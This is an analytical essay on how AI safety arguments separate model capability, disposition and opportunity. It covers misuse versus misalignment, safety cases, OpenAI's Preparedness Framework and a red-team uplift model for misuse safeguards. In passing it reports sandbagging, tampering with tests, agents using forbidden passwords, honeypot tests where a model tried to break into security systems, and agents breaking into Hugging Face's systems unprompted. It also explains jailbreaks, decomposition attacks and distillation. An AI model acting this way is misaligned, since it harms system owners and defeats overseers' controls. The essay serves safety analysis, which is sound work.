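# User access and model affordances in arguments about AI misuse and misalignment

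## Capability, motive and opportunity in arguments about AI risk

In arguments about AI safety, opportunity means the outside conditions that let a particular agent do something it is otherwise able to do. Companies that build AI models often appeal to a lack of opportunity. A company may argue that a model with dangerous skills is safe to run because criminals cannot access it, or because the model has no connection through which it could do damage by itself. Both arguments depend on conditions outside the model, which can change even if the model does not.

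The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer written requests with text. Developers can also connect a model to tools so that it can run code, send messages or edit files over many steps with little supervision. People in the field call a model set up this way an agent, a narrower sense of the word than in philosophy, where anyone who acts is an agent.

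### Being able and being in a position

Philosophers distinguish between general and specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Abilities* (2010; 2025 revision by Maier and Kikkert) illustrates the difference with a trained tennis player. When she is at the service line with a racquet and ball, she has the specific ability to serve, because every prerequisite is in place. When she is miles from a court without a racquet, she keeps the general ability but loses the specific one.

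Ordinary English blurs the difference between capability and opportunity. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) starts from J. L. Austin's observation that "can" sometimes refers to a skill, sometimes to an opportunity, and sometimes to both. In Kittle's example of opportunity alone, a British citizen "is able to apply" for a British passport whether or not he could fill in the form correctly. Similarly, "this model cannot attack a power station" could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it lacks a connection to the station.

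In 1975, the Oxford philosopher Anthony Kenny distinguished abilities, which are internal to the agent, from opportunities, which are external. Alvarez (2013), in *Agency and Two-way Powers*, quotes this distinction and Kenny's warning that the boundary does not simply follow the outline of the body. For example, illness can stop a person from using an ability that she still has, just as prison can.

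Alvarez, who writes only about human beings, asks what follows when a person has both the ability and the opportunity to do something. In some cases the person then does it without choosing to, as when someone with working ears hears a bell ring nearby. Cooking an omelette is different, because a cook who has the skill, the eggs and the pan can still decide not to make one. Ability and opportunity are therefore not enough to explain why someone did or didn't do something. The missing part of the explanation is usually called motive, as in detective stories.

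### Four terms for an AI model

Capability usually means a model's general ability. For example, a model might be able to read a web server's source code and find mistakes that let an intruder read or change what they should not. It has that capability even when nobody gives it any code to read.

Claims about capability depend on conditions that often go unstated. Kittle imagines four people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards. Marvin can do it only while one particular song plays, Mary to any heavy metal, Marty to anything classical, and Margot to any music at all. All of them keep their general ability in a silent room, but these are four different abilities because each holds over a different range of circumstances. Similarly, a tester only sees a model in particular settings, and a model that misses a flaw when it reads a program's code may find it once it can run the program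 and watch it crash. The inability claim, the strongest claim of this type, is therefore very demanding, since it means the model could not do the harmful thing even with every tool and permission.

A second problem is that a failed test is evidence of inability only if the model tried. This fits a well-known theory on which an agent is able to do something if and only if it would do it if it tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out the theory and the heavy criticism it has drawn. Researchers call a model's deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) asks developers who base their arguments on a lack of capability to allow for sandbagging, and for any capability that new tools or further training might add.

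A disposition is a tendency to behave in a particular way under certain conditions. Glass, for example, is fragile even when nothing strikes it. A model might be disposed to tamper with the automatic test on a hard programming task instead of writing code that works. A disposition is easy to mistake for a missing capability. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses can seem unable to help even though it still has the skill. A "jailbreak", a prompt worded to get around this training, may bring the skill out, and developers themselves keep "helpful-only" versions of models that lack the usual safeguards.

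In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind distinguish between teaching a model not to fulfil harmful requests and removing the dangerous capability altogether. They write that removal has so far remained technically elusive. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

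The psychologist J. J. Gibson used the term "affordance" for what a thing offers to a creature that might act on it, such as the edibility of an apple or the walkability of a trail. Writers on AI apply the term to models. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines affordances as the environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to an AI system, such as access to email. A model may be able to write a convincing letter to a supplier, but without an email account it needs a person to send it. People who act on a model's output are therefore among its affordances too.

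Affordances come in degrees. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), which aims to make test scenarios for models more lifelike, includes a scoring guide that rates them from 1, for a purely advisory conversation, to 10, for broad and direct power to act. Scorers consider factors such as writable tools, communication channels, permissions and access to sensitive information. They score what the scenario makes available, whether or not the model uses it. The guide has a separate scale for how hard the standing instructions push the model towards the behaviour under test. This separation is sensible because a model with great power to act and no pressure on it is in a very different position from one under heavy pressure with no means to act.

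Opportunity is a broader concept than affordance. A working password to a company server is an affordance, and on a night when nobody reads the server's logs it is also an opportunity to do harm unnoticed. Delaney and colleagues include monitoring in their definition of opportunity, asking whether a model or a person could do harm "undetected" despite everything the developer has set up to prevent it, from access limits to systems that watch for misbehaviour. But whether a monitor catches a model depends partly on how good the model is at hiding, which Delaney and colleagues count as a capability. A more capable model could therefore gain opportunity without anyone having changed its permissions.

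*AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misbehaviour by AI agents, blurs the distinction between capability and opportunity further. It classifies opportunities by the harmful actions open to an agent given both its capabilities and its setting. This is convenient for designing test scenarios but less so for judging a safety argument, where one needs to know which part of the claim would fail with a newer, more capable model.

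### Who intends the harm

Shah and colleagues divide the risks from AI into four areas, according to features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user intentionally instructs the system to take harmful actions against the developer's intent, such as helping a hacker attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for instance by giving its human overseers answers that it knows are wrong but that stand up to scrutiny. Mistakes are harms that the system causes unknowingly. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and burn it out because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where no change to one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would have prevented the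 harm.

The same blackout could count as misuse, misalignment, a mistake or a structural risk. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. Shah and colleagues concentrate on these two areas, and separate them because defences against a hostile person differ a great deal from defences against a hostile system. They think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should handle mistakes, and structural risks often call for new norms or institutions that a single developer cannot supply.

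When the adversary is an AI model, "intent" or "motive" is best read as shorthand for the model's dispositions. Shah and colleagues define misalignment using what they call a very expansive notion of knowing. It includes cases where a model has learned a bias as something like an instinct, and cases where training has led a model to treat a harmful action as good. Neither case involves malice or a secret plan.

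Both definitions refer to the developer's wishes, so if a company set its own model to do harm, that would count as neither misuse nor misalignment. Defining misuse more plainly, as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm whatever the developer wanted, would cover this case. Shah and colleagues also say explicitly that their areas overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, which anyone with a copy can use to run it. Some writers would drop the division between misuse and misalignment altogether.

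### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. It does not have to be a formal proof or show that the risk is zero, though Delaney and colleagues note that in some industries the term may imply a higher standard than it does for AI. For a model used inside a company, they would have the developer argue that the model adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available systems and tools.

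Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 paper *Safety Cases* is a common starting point, sort the arguments into four kinds:

- Inability: the system is not capable of causing a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: the system may be capable of it, but the measures around the system would prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe, but it would reliably behave as its developer intends.
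- Deference: AI advisers with a good record of judgement hold that the system is safe, and people have reason to rely on them.

Inability arguments concern capability, control arguments largely concern opportunity, and trustworthiness arguments concern motive. Deference arguments fit none of these categories because they depend on the reliability of a different system.

Delaney and colleagues want developers to go through the detective's list of means, motive and opportunity twice, once for a model that misbehaves by itself and once for an employee who abuses it. They credit the three-factor version to METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. The evidence differs at almost every step. To assess an employee's motive, a company has security vetting and records of past violations. To assess a model's motive, it has, among other things, "honeypot" tests, which place the model where it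 appears to have an unwatched chance to act against its developer. The evidence on an employee's opportunity includes counts of who has which level of access and defences against social engineering, in which people talk their way past controls. The evidence on a model's opportunity includes its tasks and permissions, the systems that monitor it, and trials of whether those systems would catch it.

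They also predict that arguments from a lack of means are the most likely to weaken, because models keep improving. Arguments from a lack of opportunity are strongest when testers regularly try to break the controls, which can fail in unforeseen ways. In the long run they expect motive to matter most, because they think controls alone would be a fragile defence against a powerful misaligned model. This forecast would be wrong if controls improved as fast as the models they contain. The part about means is the hardest to dispute, since a claim that a model lacks some skill has to be established again for every stronger model.

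### One model in two settings

The flaw-finding model shows how much depends on the setting. Suppose its developer runs it in two ways.

In the first setting, the model is a chat service. Customers open an account, paste in some code and read the reply. The model has no tools, so if it points out a flaw in a web server's login page, only the customer can go on to fix or exploit it. This setting belongs at or near 1 on the ten-point scale of affordances. Even so, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that human misuse can do severe harm through systems with little autonomy.

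In the second setting, the same model works as an agent on its developer's network. Staff ask it to find and repair weaknesses in the company's systems overnight. It reads the company's code, runs programs and has passwords to live servers, and nobody outside the company can send it a request. This setting belongs near the top of the scale. The model's capability is the same in both settings, but the opportunities differ. An opportunity always belongs to a particular agent, which is the customer in the first setting and the model in the second.

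The second setting is a case of internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model, including before any public release. Delaney and colleagues include both unreleased models and released ones that staff run with greater capabilities, wider access or fewer safety filters. Internal models and the employees who use them often have access to the company's model weights, its security controls, and the systems on which it trains and tests models. Outsiders see little of this use. The period before release can also be long. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before the public launch.

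A developer who wants an agent's help without these dangers may put it in a sandbox, a computing environment where a program can run, and even cause damage, without affecting anything outside. The flaw-finding agent, for example, might work on a copy of the company's code with no connection to the live servers. It would be as good at finding flaws as before. The protection comes entirely from the sandbox's isolation, so one overlooked network connection is enough to undo it.

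The example is close to a real case. Anthropic used an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. It released the model to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to make it generally available. It cited the model's skill at finding and exploiting, without human help, "zero-day" flaws, which a program's makers do not yet know about. Anthropic believed broad access would have sped up attacks on major operating systems and browsers.

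## Two claims about opportunity: what users can get and what the model can do

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of the danger from attackers, but that reason does not settle what the model could do on the company's own network. The statement "the model has no opportunity to cause harm" blurs these two matters because it does not specify whether it is about attackers' opportunity to misuse the model or the model's own opportunity to act.

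We can check a claim that a user or model cannot do something only if it names the agent, the act and the setting. People often leave one out. "Nobody can use the model to break into a server" doesn't name a setting, so it may be true of the public product but false of the version that staff run without filters. "The sandbox removes the opportunity for harm" doesn't name an agent, so it may be true of the model inside the sandbox but false of an employee who reads the model's output and acts on it elsewhere.

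For the flaw-finding model, two complete claims would be the following. (An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that takes advantage of a flaw.)

- The claim about users: people who want to break into web servers cannot get a working exploit from the model through the public chat service, given its account checks, its refusals and the monitoring of its conversations.
- The claim about the model: the model cannot damage a live server during the overnight repair work, given the tools, passwords and connections it has there and the people and programs that watch it.

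The claim about what users can get is easy to defend for the overnight agent, which takes no requests from outsiders, and the claim about what the model can do is easy to defend for the chat service, which has no tools. Each claim is hard to defend in the other setting. A developer could truthfully make both easy claims without addressing whether a customer can get an exploit from the chat service or what the agent can do with a password.

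The scope of a claim also depends on which act it names. A skilled attacker may need only a description of the flaw, so a claim that covers only "working exploits" would leave out that attacker. A claim about damage to live servers leaves out an agent that copies confidential files.

People who make claims about capability often leave the setting unspecified on purpose. In *Path to Astra* (2026), its account of preparing the GPT-6 Astra model for release, OpenAI writes that Astra, "with the right tools and access", can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits without a person guiding each step. This describes a general ability. Whether Astra could attack a particular company on a particular night depends on the tools and access it has then.

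### Two chains of events

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) maps AI risks step by step from a hazard, through an event, to a harm. For biological weapons, Chin treats the model's capability as the hazard, since the same knowledge serves medical research. Chin also avoids the usual phrase "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. In the flaw-finding example, the model's skill is the hazard for both misuse and misalignment, but the steps that follow are different.

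A case of misuse takes four steps:

1. A person intends harm, for example to steal a shop's customer records.
2. The person obtains access to the model.
3. The person gets the dangerous help, because the model does not refuse and no monitor cuts the conversation off.
4. The person turns the help into action by running the exploit on the shop's server before the shop repairs the flaw.

A case of misalignment takes three:

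1. The model is disposed to act harmfully in the circumstances of its task. For example, when a repair stalls, it tends to use any password it can find, including ones that its instructions forbid.
2. The setting affords the act: such a password is within reach and the server accepts it.
3. Nobody stops the model in time.

A developer can show that harm won't happen by one of these routes by showing that a single step reliably fails, but someone arguing that harm is likely has to defend every step. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not automatically support the whole pathway. They add that blocking an essential step lowers the risk of that pathway, though other routes to the same harm may stay open.

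An access restriction can block misuse at its second step, and sometimes at its third. It can't block misalignment, because no step of misalignment involves anyone opening an account.

A person can also obtain access by stealing a copy of the model, or by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how an attacker could use distillation to build a model with similar skills but without the original safeguards. Closing the attacker's account would not disable that second model. OpenAI is especially concerned about attackers extracting the reasoning its models generate before they answer, because it is valuable training data. In an internal test, automated attacks recovered this reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time from the later GPT-6.2 Astra with updated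 safeguards.

### Means for a person, opportunity for a model

The word "access" causes some of the confusion because it can refer to a criminal's access to the model or to the model's access to a server. The two play different roles in the detective's list of means, motive and opportunity.

Suppose the criminal cannot find flaws in code. The shop's server is always online, so he already has an opportunity to attack it, but he lacks the means. An account on the chat service would supply them, and taking the account away would remove them. The overnight agent already has the skill, so it needs only the opportunity, which comes from a setting with a password and a connection. Taking away its password removes that opportunity.

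It is still reasonable to call a criminal's account with an AI model an opportunity, since it is a condition outside the person. But it is an opportunity to obtain an exploit, which then becomes his means of breaking into the shop. The claim "Restricted access removes the opportunity for attacks" confuses the opportunity to get help with the opportunity to attack, and a careless reader can also mistake the criminal's opportunity for the model's.

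A criminal who loses his account may turn to another company's model or hire an expert, so the developer needs to know how much uplift its own model gave him over those alternatives. When a developer takes a password away from an AI agent, the agent still has its skills, so the developer needs to know what else it can reach, such as a second password in an old file.

### Four kinds of deployment

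The two claims concern different agents, so a deployment can satisfy both, only one or neither. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in a model's life: research in sandboxes with no live internet connection, use by employees, and release to the public. Three of the four deployments below come from these stages, and the fourth is a chat service without tools.

| | The model can act on systems outside its sandbox or chat window | The model cannot act on them |
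|---|---|---|
| Malicious people can get access | A coding agent on public sale that runs programs on the customer's computer | A public chat service without tools |
| Malicious people cannot get access | An unreleased agent that employees connect to company systems | A model in training in a sandbox with no live internet connection |

An agent can have broad access before it is released. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same policy, OpenAI employees can give internal models access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

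A developer can change who has access to a model without changing what the model can do, and vice versa. If it gives the chat service a tool that logs in to customers' servers, the model can act on those servers, but its customers stay the same. If it sells the employees' agent to the public, criminals gain access to an agent with the same tools as before. Under OpenAI's plan for Astra, a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work first, and access would widen later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

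"Cannot" in the table describes the developer's design, which may fail in practice. An employee may turn out to be malicious, or a sandbox may have a flaw. In September 2026, for example, a model in training at OpenAI got limited internet access because the network was misconfigured.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the two chains respond to a change. They are not estimates of either risk.

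Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model has a million customer accounts, one per person. One holder in 10,000 intends to attack somebody. One in ten of those gets a working exploit despite the refusals and monitors, and one in five of the people with an exploit carries out a successful attack. The expected number of attacks in a year is

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 2.

The developer also runs the model as an agent on its own network 100,000 times a year. In one run in 10,000 the model is disposed to do something harmful. The setting affords the act in half of those runs, and in one in five of the remaining cases nobody stops it in time. The expected number of harmful acts is

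100,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1.

Now the developer closes the public service but keeps serving fifty vetted firms with 200 users each. That leaves 10,000 accounts, while the agent runs continue as before.

| | One million accounts | Fifty vetted firms |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected attacks by users in a year | 2 | 0.02 |
| Agent runs | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected harmful acts by the agent in a year | 1 | 1 |

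Attacks by users fall a hundredfold, from 2 to 0.02, while the agent's harmful acts stay at 1. Total incidents drop from 3 to 1.02, and the agent now causes about 98% of those that remain. The developer could instead keep its million customers and move the agent onto an isolated copy of the code, where the harmful act is possible in one case in a hundred. The agent's harmful acts then fall to 0.02, while attacks by users stay at 2.

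Multiplying the fractions is valid only if each one is calculated given that the earlier steps have happened. The one-in-ten chance of getting past the refusals must be the rate among people who intend harm, and they will probably try harder than the average customer. Likewise, the chance that nobody stops the agent must be the chance in runs where it is disposed to do harm, and in those runs it may also be disposed to hide what it does.

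A change at one step can also affect another. Vetting should lower the share of users who intend harm, but developers often give vetted customers more help. For example, Astra's published test results on writing exploits reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default settings. If every malicious user at the fifty firms could get an exploit, the expected number of attacks would be 0.2, which is ten times the figure in the table but still a tenth of the original figure.

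The agent's figure stays at 1 only because the developer runs the agents itself. If customers had been running them, closing their accounts would also have reduced the number of runs, and both products would have fallen. If the developer used the freed computers for more runs of its own, the agent's figure would rise.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against always multiplying capability, autonomy and access, because this hides differences between mechanisms. Keeping a separate product for each chain avoids part of that problem. Adding the products is more doubtful, since the total of 3 gives a raid on one shop the same weight as the loss of a company's whole network. An average also hides how failures cluster. One hole in the sandbox may be open to every run at once, so an average of one harmful act a year could mean several years with none and then many in a single week.

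OpenAI has published measurements relevant to a link in each chain. On its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. These are rates per request, but the misuse chain depends on whether a malicious user ever gets help. If each attempt against Astra independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a monitor may catch the user first, so the true figure could be well below 83% or, for a skilled attacker, above it.

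The other measurement concerns the model's disposition. OpenAI added honeypots to very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, tried in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A model could do well on the refusal test and badly on the honeypot test, because nobody asks it to attack the surrounding systems in the latter.

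### OpenAI's two pathways

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, already treats the two chains separately. It sets capability thresholds called High and Critical and describes the safeguards each requires. It considers safeguards against "a malicious user" separately from those against "a misaligned model", and lists different claims and tests for each, such as resistance to jailbreaks for users and restricted permissions for models.

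Some of the thresholds specify the agent. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known threats, so the agent is a person. One way for a model to reach Critical is to complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention, once someone connects it to tools and equipment. In that case the agent is the model, and the definition also specifies part of the setting.

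For High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse for external deployment and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. This fits the idea that outsiders are the danger after release and the model is the danger inside the company, which is too simple because a coding agent sold to the public can also misbehave on a customer's computer. The entry requires no misalignment safeguards for that case. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI does propose a misalignment report for models that combine High capability with the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction.

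User access and model affordances are also not fully separate. When an outside adversary subverts an agent, OpenAI counts the harm on the model's side, although a person is behind it. OpenAI also notes that refusals and usage monitoring, which it designed against malicious users, can limit a misaligned model that tries to use its own or another model's skills.

By September 2026 OpenAI no longer tied each danger to a single setting. Astra was the first model it designated Critical, and *Path to Astra* describes two pathways to severe cyber harm, malicious actors who use the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI states that the second pathway could cause harm "even in the absence of a malicious user" and applies to internal development as well as external deployment. It therefore added monitoring for misaligned actions to the public product, similar to the monitoring it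 uses internally. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an OpenAI policy paper, gives an example of each pathway. Criminals could use AI to steal passwords, and OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during internal tests, although nobody had told them to target it.

The framework itself may change. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI has since called for safeguards that apply before a model has any customers. Developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration.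 OpenAI says it relies heavily on sandboxing at that stage because it cannot yet fully rely on the model's alignment to prevent harm.

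## What must be shown to claim that malicious people cannot use a model

The developer of the flaw-finding model cannot use an inability argument, because the model can find flaws. Shah and colleagues say that a model with dangerous capabilities needs explicit safeguards instead. Before selling the chat service, the developer has to show that people who want those capabilities can't get them, or can't get enough of them to matter.

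OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* offers three claims for arguing that malicious users cannot cause severe harm with a model: robustness, usage monitoring and trust-based access. OpenAI would list every plausible known way for a malicious user to cause such harm and cover each with at least one of the claims. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which excludes much smaller crimes such as a raid on one shop.

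### Robustness, monitoring and trust

Robustness means that users cannot get dangerous help out of the model, for example because it refuses harmful requests and keeps refusing when people try jailbreaks. A developer can train the model to refuse, or filter dangerous material out of its training data. The most useful test on OpenAI's list is red teaming that measures successes relative to the resources spent. Knowing that testers found two jailbreaks means little without knowing how long they spent looking. The refusal rate that OpenAI reports for Astra also lacks information about the effort spent trying to get past refusals.

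A model is not robust to misuse if a malicious user can afford a universal jailbreak, a method that gets it to answer more or less any harmful question. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of these for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of its roughly 1,500 attacks. FAR.AI did not test adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes approach after each refusal, so a patient attacker could still jailbreak the models that passed.

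With usage monitoring, a model can sometimes fail to refuse, as long as software and human reviewers catch malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. OpenAI would measure how many harmful conversations the monitors catch, how many of their alarms are correct, how fast staff act on them, and how long it takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak. It would also have testers try to open a certain number of accounts undetected, because a ban achieves little if the banned person can quickly open a new account.

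Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms when few users are malicious. In the invented service, 100 of the million accounts belong to people who intend harm. If a monitor flags 90 of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts belong to malicious users. Evidence that malicious people cannot use the model should therefore include how many reviewers are available to check flagged accounts.

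Monitoring cannot prevent harm from a user who needs only one answer and copies it before anyone reads the alarm, because the ban comes too late. OpenAI tries to address this by having Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that it rates as higher risk, and by giving its monitors more context on those accounts.

Trust-based access rests on the claim that the people who get the model will not use it to cause severe harm. This claim concerns users' motives, although developers use it to justify decisions about opportunity, meaning who gets access. Evidence for it includes long-standing customer relationships, identity checks that make users traceable, and checks that stop banned people from returning with new accounts. Yet the only test that OpenAI's framework lists for this claim is to widen access in stages and watch for abuse.

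A record of no detected abuse is weak evidence when the group of vetted users grows quickly. Suppose the first 300 users go a year without any detected abuse. At the usual 95% confidence level, the share of abusers could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 100 abusers among 10,000 users. This estimate holds only if monitors would have noticed the abuse and later users resemble the first 300, who probably got the closest vetting. If one person could cause severe harm with the model, a single vetted user who turns malicious is enough to defeat the claim that malicious people cannot use it.

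### Why OpenAI stopped re-running capability tests

OpenAI used to check safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. The 2025 framework calls this approach "flawed" and replaces it with a separate assessment of each safeguard.

OpenAI does not spell out the flaw, but its account of capability testing suggests one. Capability tests are meant to estimate everything an adversary could extract, so OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If the company puts the same questions to the safeguarded model, the model may refuse them all and score zero, whether a jailbreak takes five minutes or five months to find. The score also does not measure the effect of bans, identity checks or human reviewers, which play no part when a company tests its own model.

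### Measuring the effort needed to get past safeguards

Separate assessments give a developer several results but no rule for combining them. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute asks what measure of a safeguard's strength would show a developer that the risk is low enough. The institute worked with outside researchers on one answer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents it for a hypothetical developer that wants to show that the expected large-scale harm from its AI assistant stays below a threshold, T.

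The attacker in the example is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer has already found that the assistant would help such a person if it had no safeguards, so the developer cannot argue that the assistant is incapable of helping.

Experts first write a set of requests that the novice would need answered. They keep it from the team that builds the safeguards, so that nobody can tune the safeguards to the test. Red teamers then try to get the safeguarded model to answer the requests. They can use any wording, start with the easiest requests and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker could. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for help as useful as the unguarded model's. The scores give a curve for each red teamer, showing the number of requests fulfilled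 against the time spent evading safeguards.

If the red team did not try hard, the safeguards would look stronger than they are. Its contractors therefore earn a bonus for raising the risk estimate, hold no shares in the developer, and are dropped if they do much worse than their peers. The developer also pays members of the public who fulfil requests.

Banning testers would interrupt their search for jailbreaks, so the developer instead tells them when a real user would have lost the account and adds to their score the time needed to replace it. A second red team estimates this time by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks. Suppose a tester gets 40 requests answered in 12 days of jailbreaking and would have lost four accounts. If replacing an account takes two days, the total is 20 days, or half a day per request.

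The test must also account for patching, since the developer in the example retrains its models every 24 hours to block newly found jailbreaks. A tester with a new jailbreak could get the whole set of requests answered within that time, but a real novice would gain little from this, because the experts judge that he can't benefit from more than three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore patches after three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

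### From effort to expected harm

A delay lowers the risk only if it causes some people to fail or give up. Clymer and colleagues estimate this with an uplift model. Let *a* be the number of attempts in a year and *D* the damage done by a successful one. Novices differ in how long they will persist, and f(t) is the distribution of that time. The chance of success after time *t* is p(t). The expected harm in a year is

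R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant. The red team's results enter through p(t). A novice who makes *Q* requests a day needs r/Q days to make *r* requests of an unguarded model. With safeguards in place he also spends E(r) days getting past them, so

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

He reaches the same chance of success as before, only later.

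The paper's figures of three requests a day and a minimum of two weeks give 42 requests in 14 days on the unguarded model. If evading the safeguards takes a hypothetical half a day per request, the novice needs another 21 days, so two weeks' progress takes him five weeks.

Estimating harm from delay requires more inputs, which are also invented here. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year and novices persist for 60 days on average. Each day of work adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success without an assistant and 0.1 points with an unguarded one. With the safeguards in place, novices spend 24 of the 60 days making progress and 36 on evasion, so each day adds an average of 0.04 points. Because all of these rates are constant, the calculation needs only the average persistence.

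| | Average chance of success | Expected successes in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| Safeguarded assistant | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| Unguarded assistant | 6% | 6 |

The uplift is 1.8 extra successes a year, compared with 5.4 for the unguarded assistant. If T allowed only one extra success a year, the developer would have to strengthen the safeguards before releasing the model, until testers needed about 0.92 days per request instead of half a day. This calculation gives the developer a rule for acting on red-team results, which the separate assessments lack.

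The printed formula for risk without an assistant contains the unguarded model's curve, presumably by mistake, since it would make the uplift in this example negative (2.4 − 6). The formula for the safeguarded model can also understate the risk when evasion is very slow. At five days per request, it gives the novice a 0.375% chance of success, below the 0.6% for unaided work. A real novice would stop asking the model and carry on without it, so the developer should treat 0.6% as the minimum.

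Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and admit that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed seems the hardest to defend. If the assistant led another 50 people a year to try, there would be 3.6 successes with safeguards, and the uplift would be 3. Clymer and colleagues also treat attempts as independent, but one published jailbreak helps every attacker at once.

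The baseline can also change. Suppose another company released an equally capable model without safeguards. Novices would then succeed six times a year whatever this developer did, so its own model would add no uplift, even though total harm had risen tenfold. OpenAI's framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in such a case, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's.

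### Keeping the estimate current after release

A red team before release is small compared with the public that later gets the model. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working for as long as the model is on sale, lets it search the internet for jailbreaks others have found, and adds the new results to the uplift model. If the estimate is on course to reach T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

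Clymer and colleagues justify the month with a simulation in which somebody publishes a universal jailbreak and the safeguards stop working completely. The simulated risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that reacts within a month would act two months before that point. The risk rises slowly because novices still need time to use the extra help. In the invented example, a novice who is 60 days into an attempt has a 2.4% chance of success. Once the safeguards fail, he gains 0.1 points a day instead of 0.04, and 30 days later he is at 5.4% instead of 3.6%.

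This argument requires evidence that the developer can react within a month. Clymer and colleagues recommend practice drills. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave drills a lower priority and focused on continuous red teaming, which finds vulnerabilities but doesn't show how fast the company can fix them.

The argument also requires attackers to be slow. Someone using the flaw-finding model to rob a shop may need only one exploit and an evening. Clymer and colleagues say their kind of safety case is hard to justify where a small number of requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats to future work. That is a serious gap for cybersecurity, where the developer may have to rely on refusals or on choosing its customers.

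### Checking who is asking

In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) distinguishes controls built into an AI system from controls built into the procedure for getting access to it. A developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical texts from the training data, or it could vet users and turn away anyone who hopes to use it for diagnosis.

Vetting is most useful when the danger of a request depends on who makes it. A shop's programmer and a thief might both ask where the shop's login page is vulnerable. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, calls such requests the grey zone. In a decomposition attack, an attacker exploits this zone by splitting a harmful request into a series of ordinary questions. This requires no jailbreak, so a red team that tests only for jailbreaks would miss it.

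Wybitul proposes that models refuse grey-zone requests by default and that users unlock particular categories of knowledge by proving who they are. Experts would sort the knowledge by field and risk. For moderate risks, a one-off identity check costing under $2 per user would be enough. For high risks, the user would need an existing professional credential, such as a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens. Software would check each answer against the user's credentials, then release it, log it for review, or refuse and explain which credential is missing.

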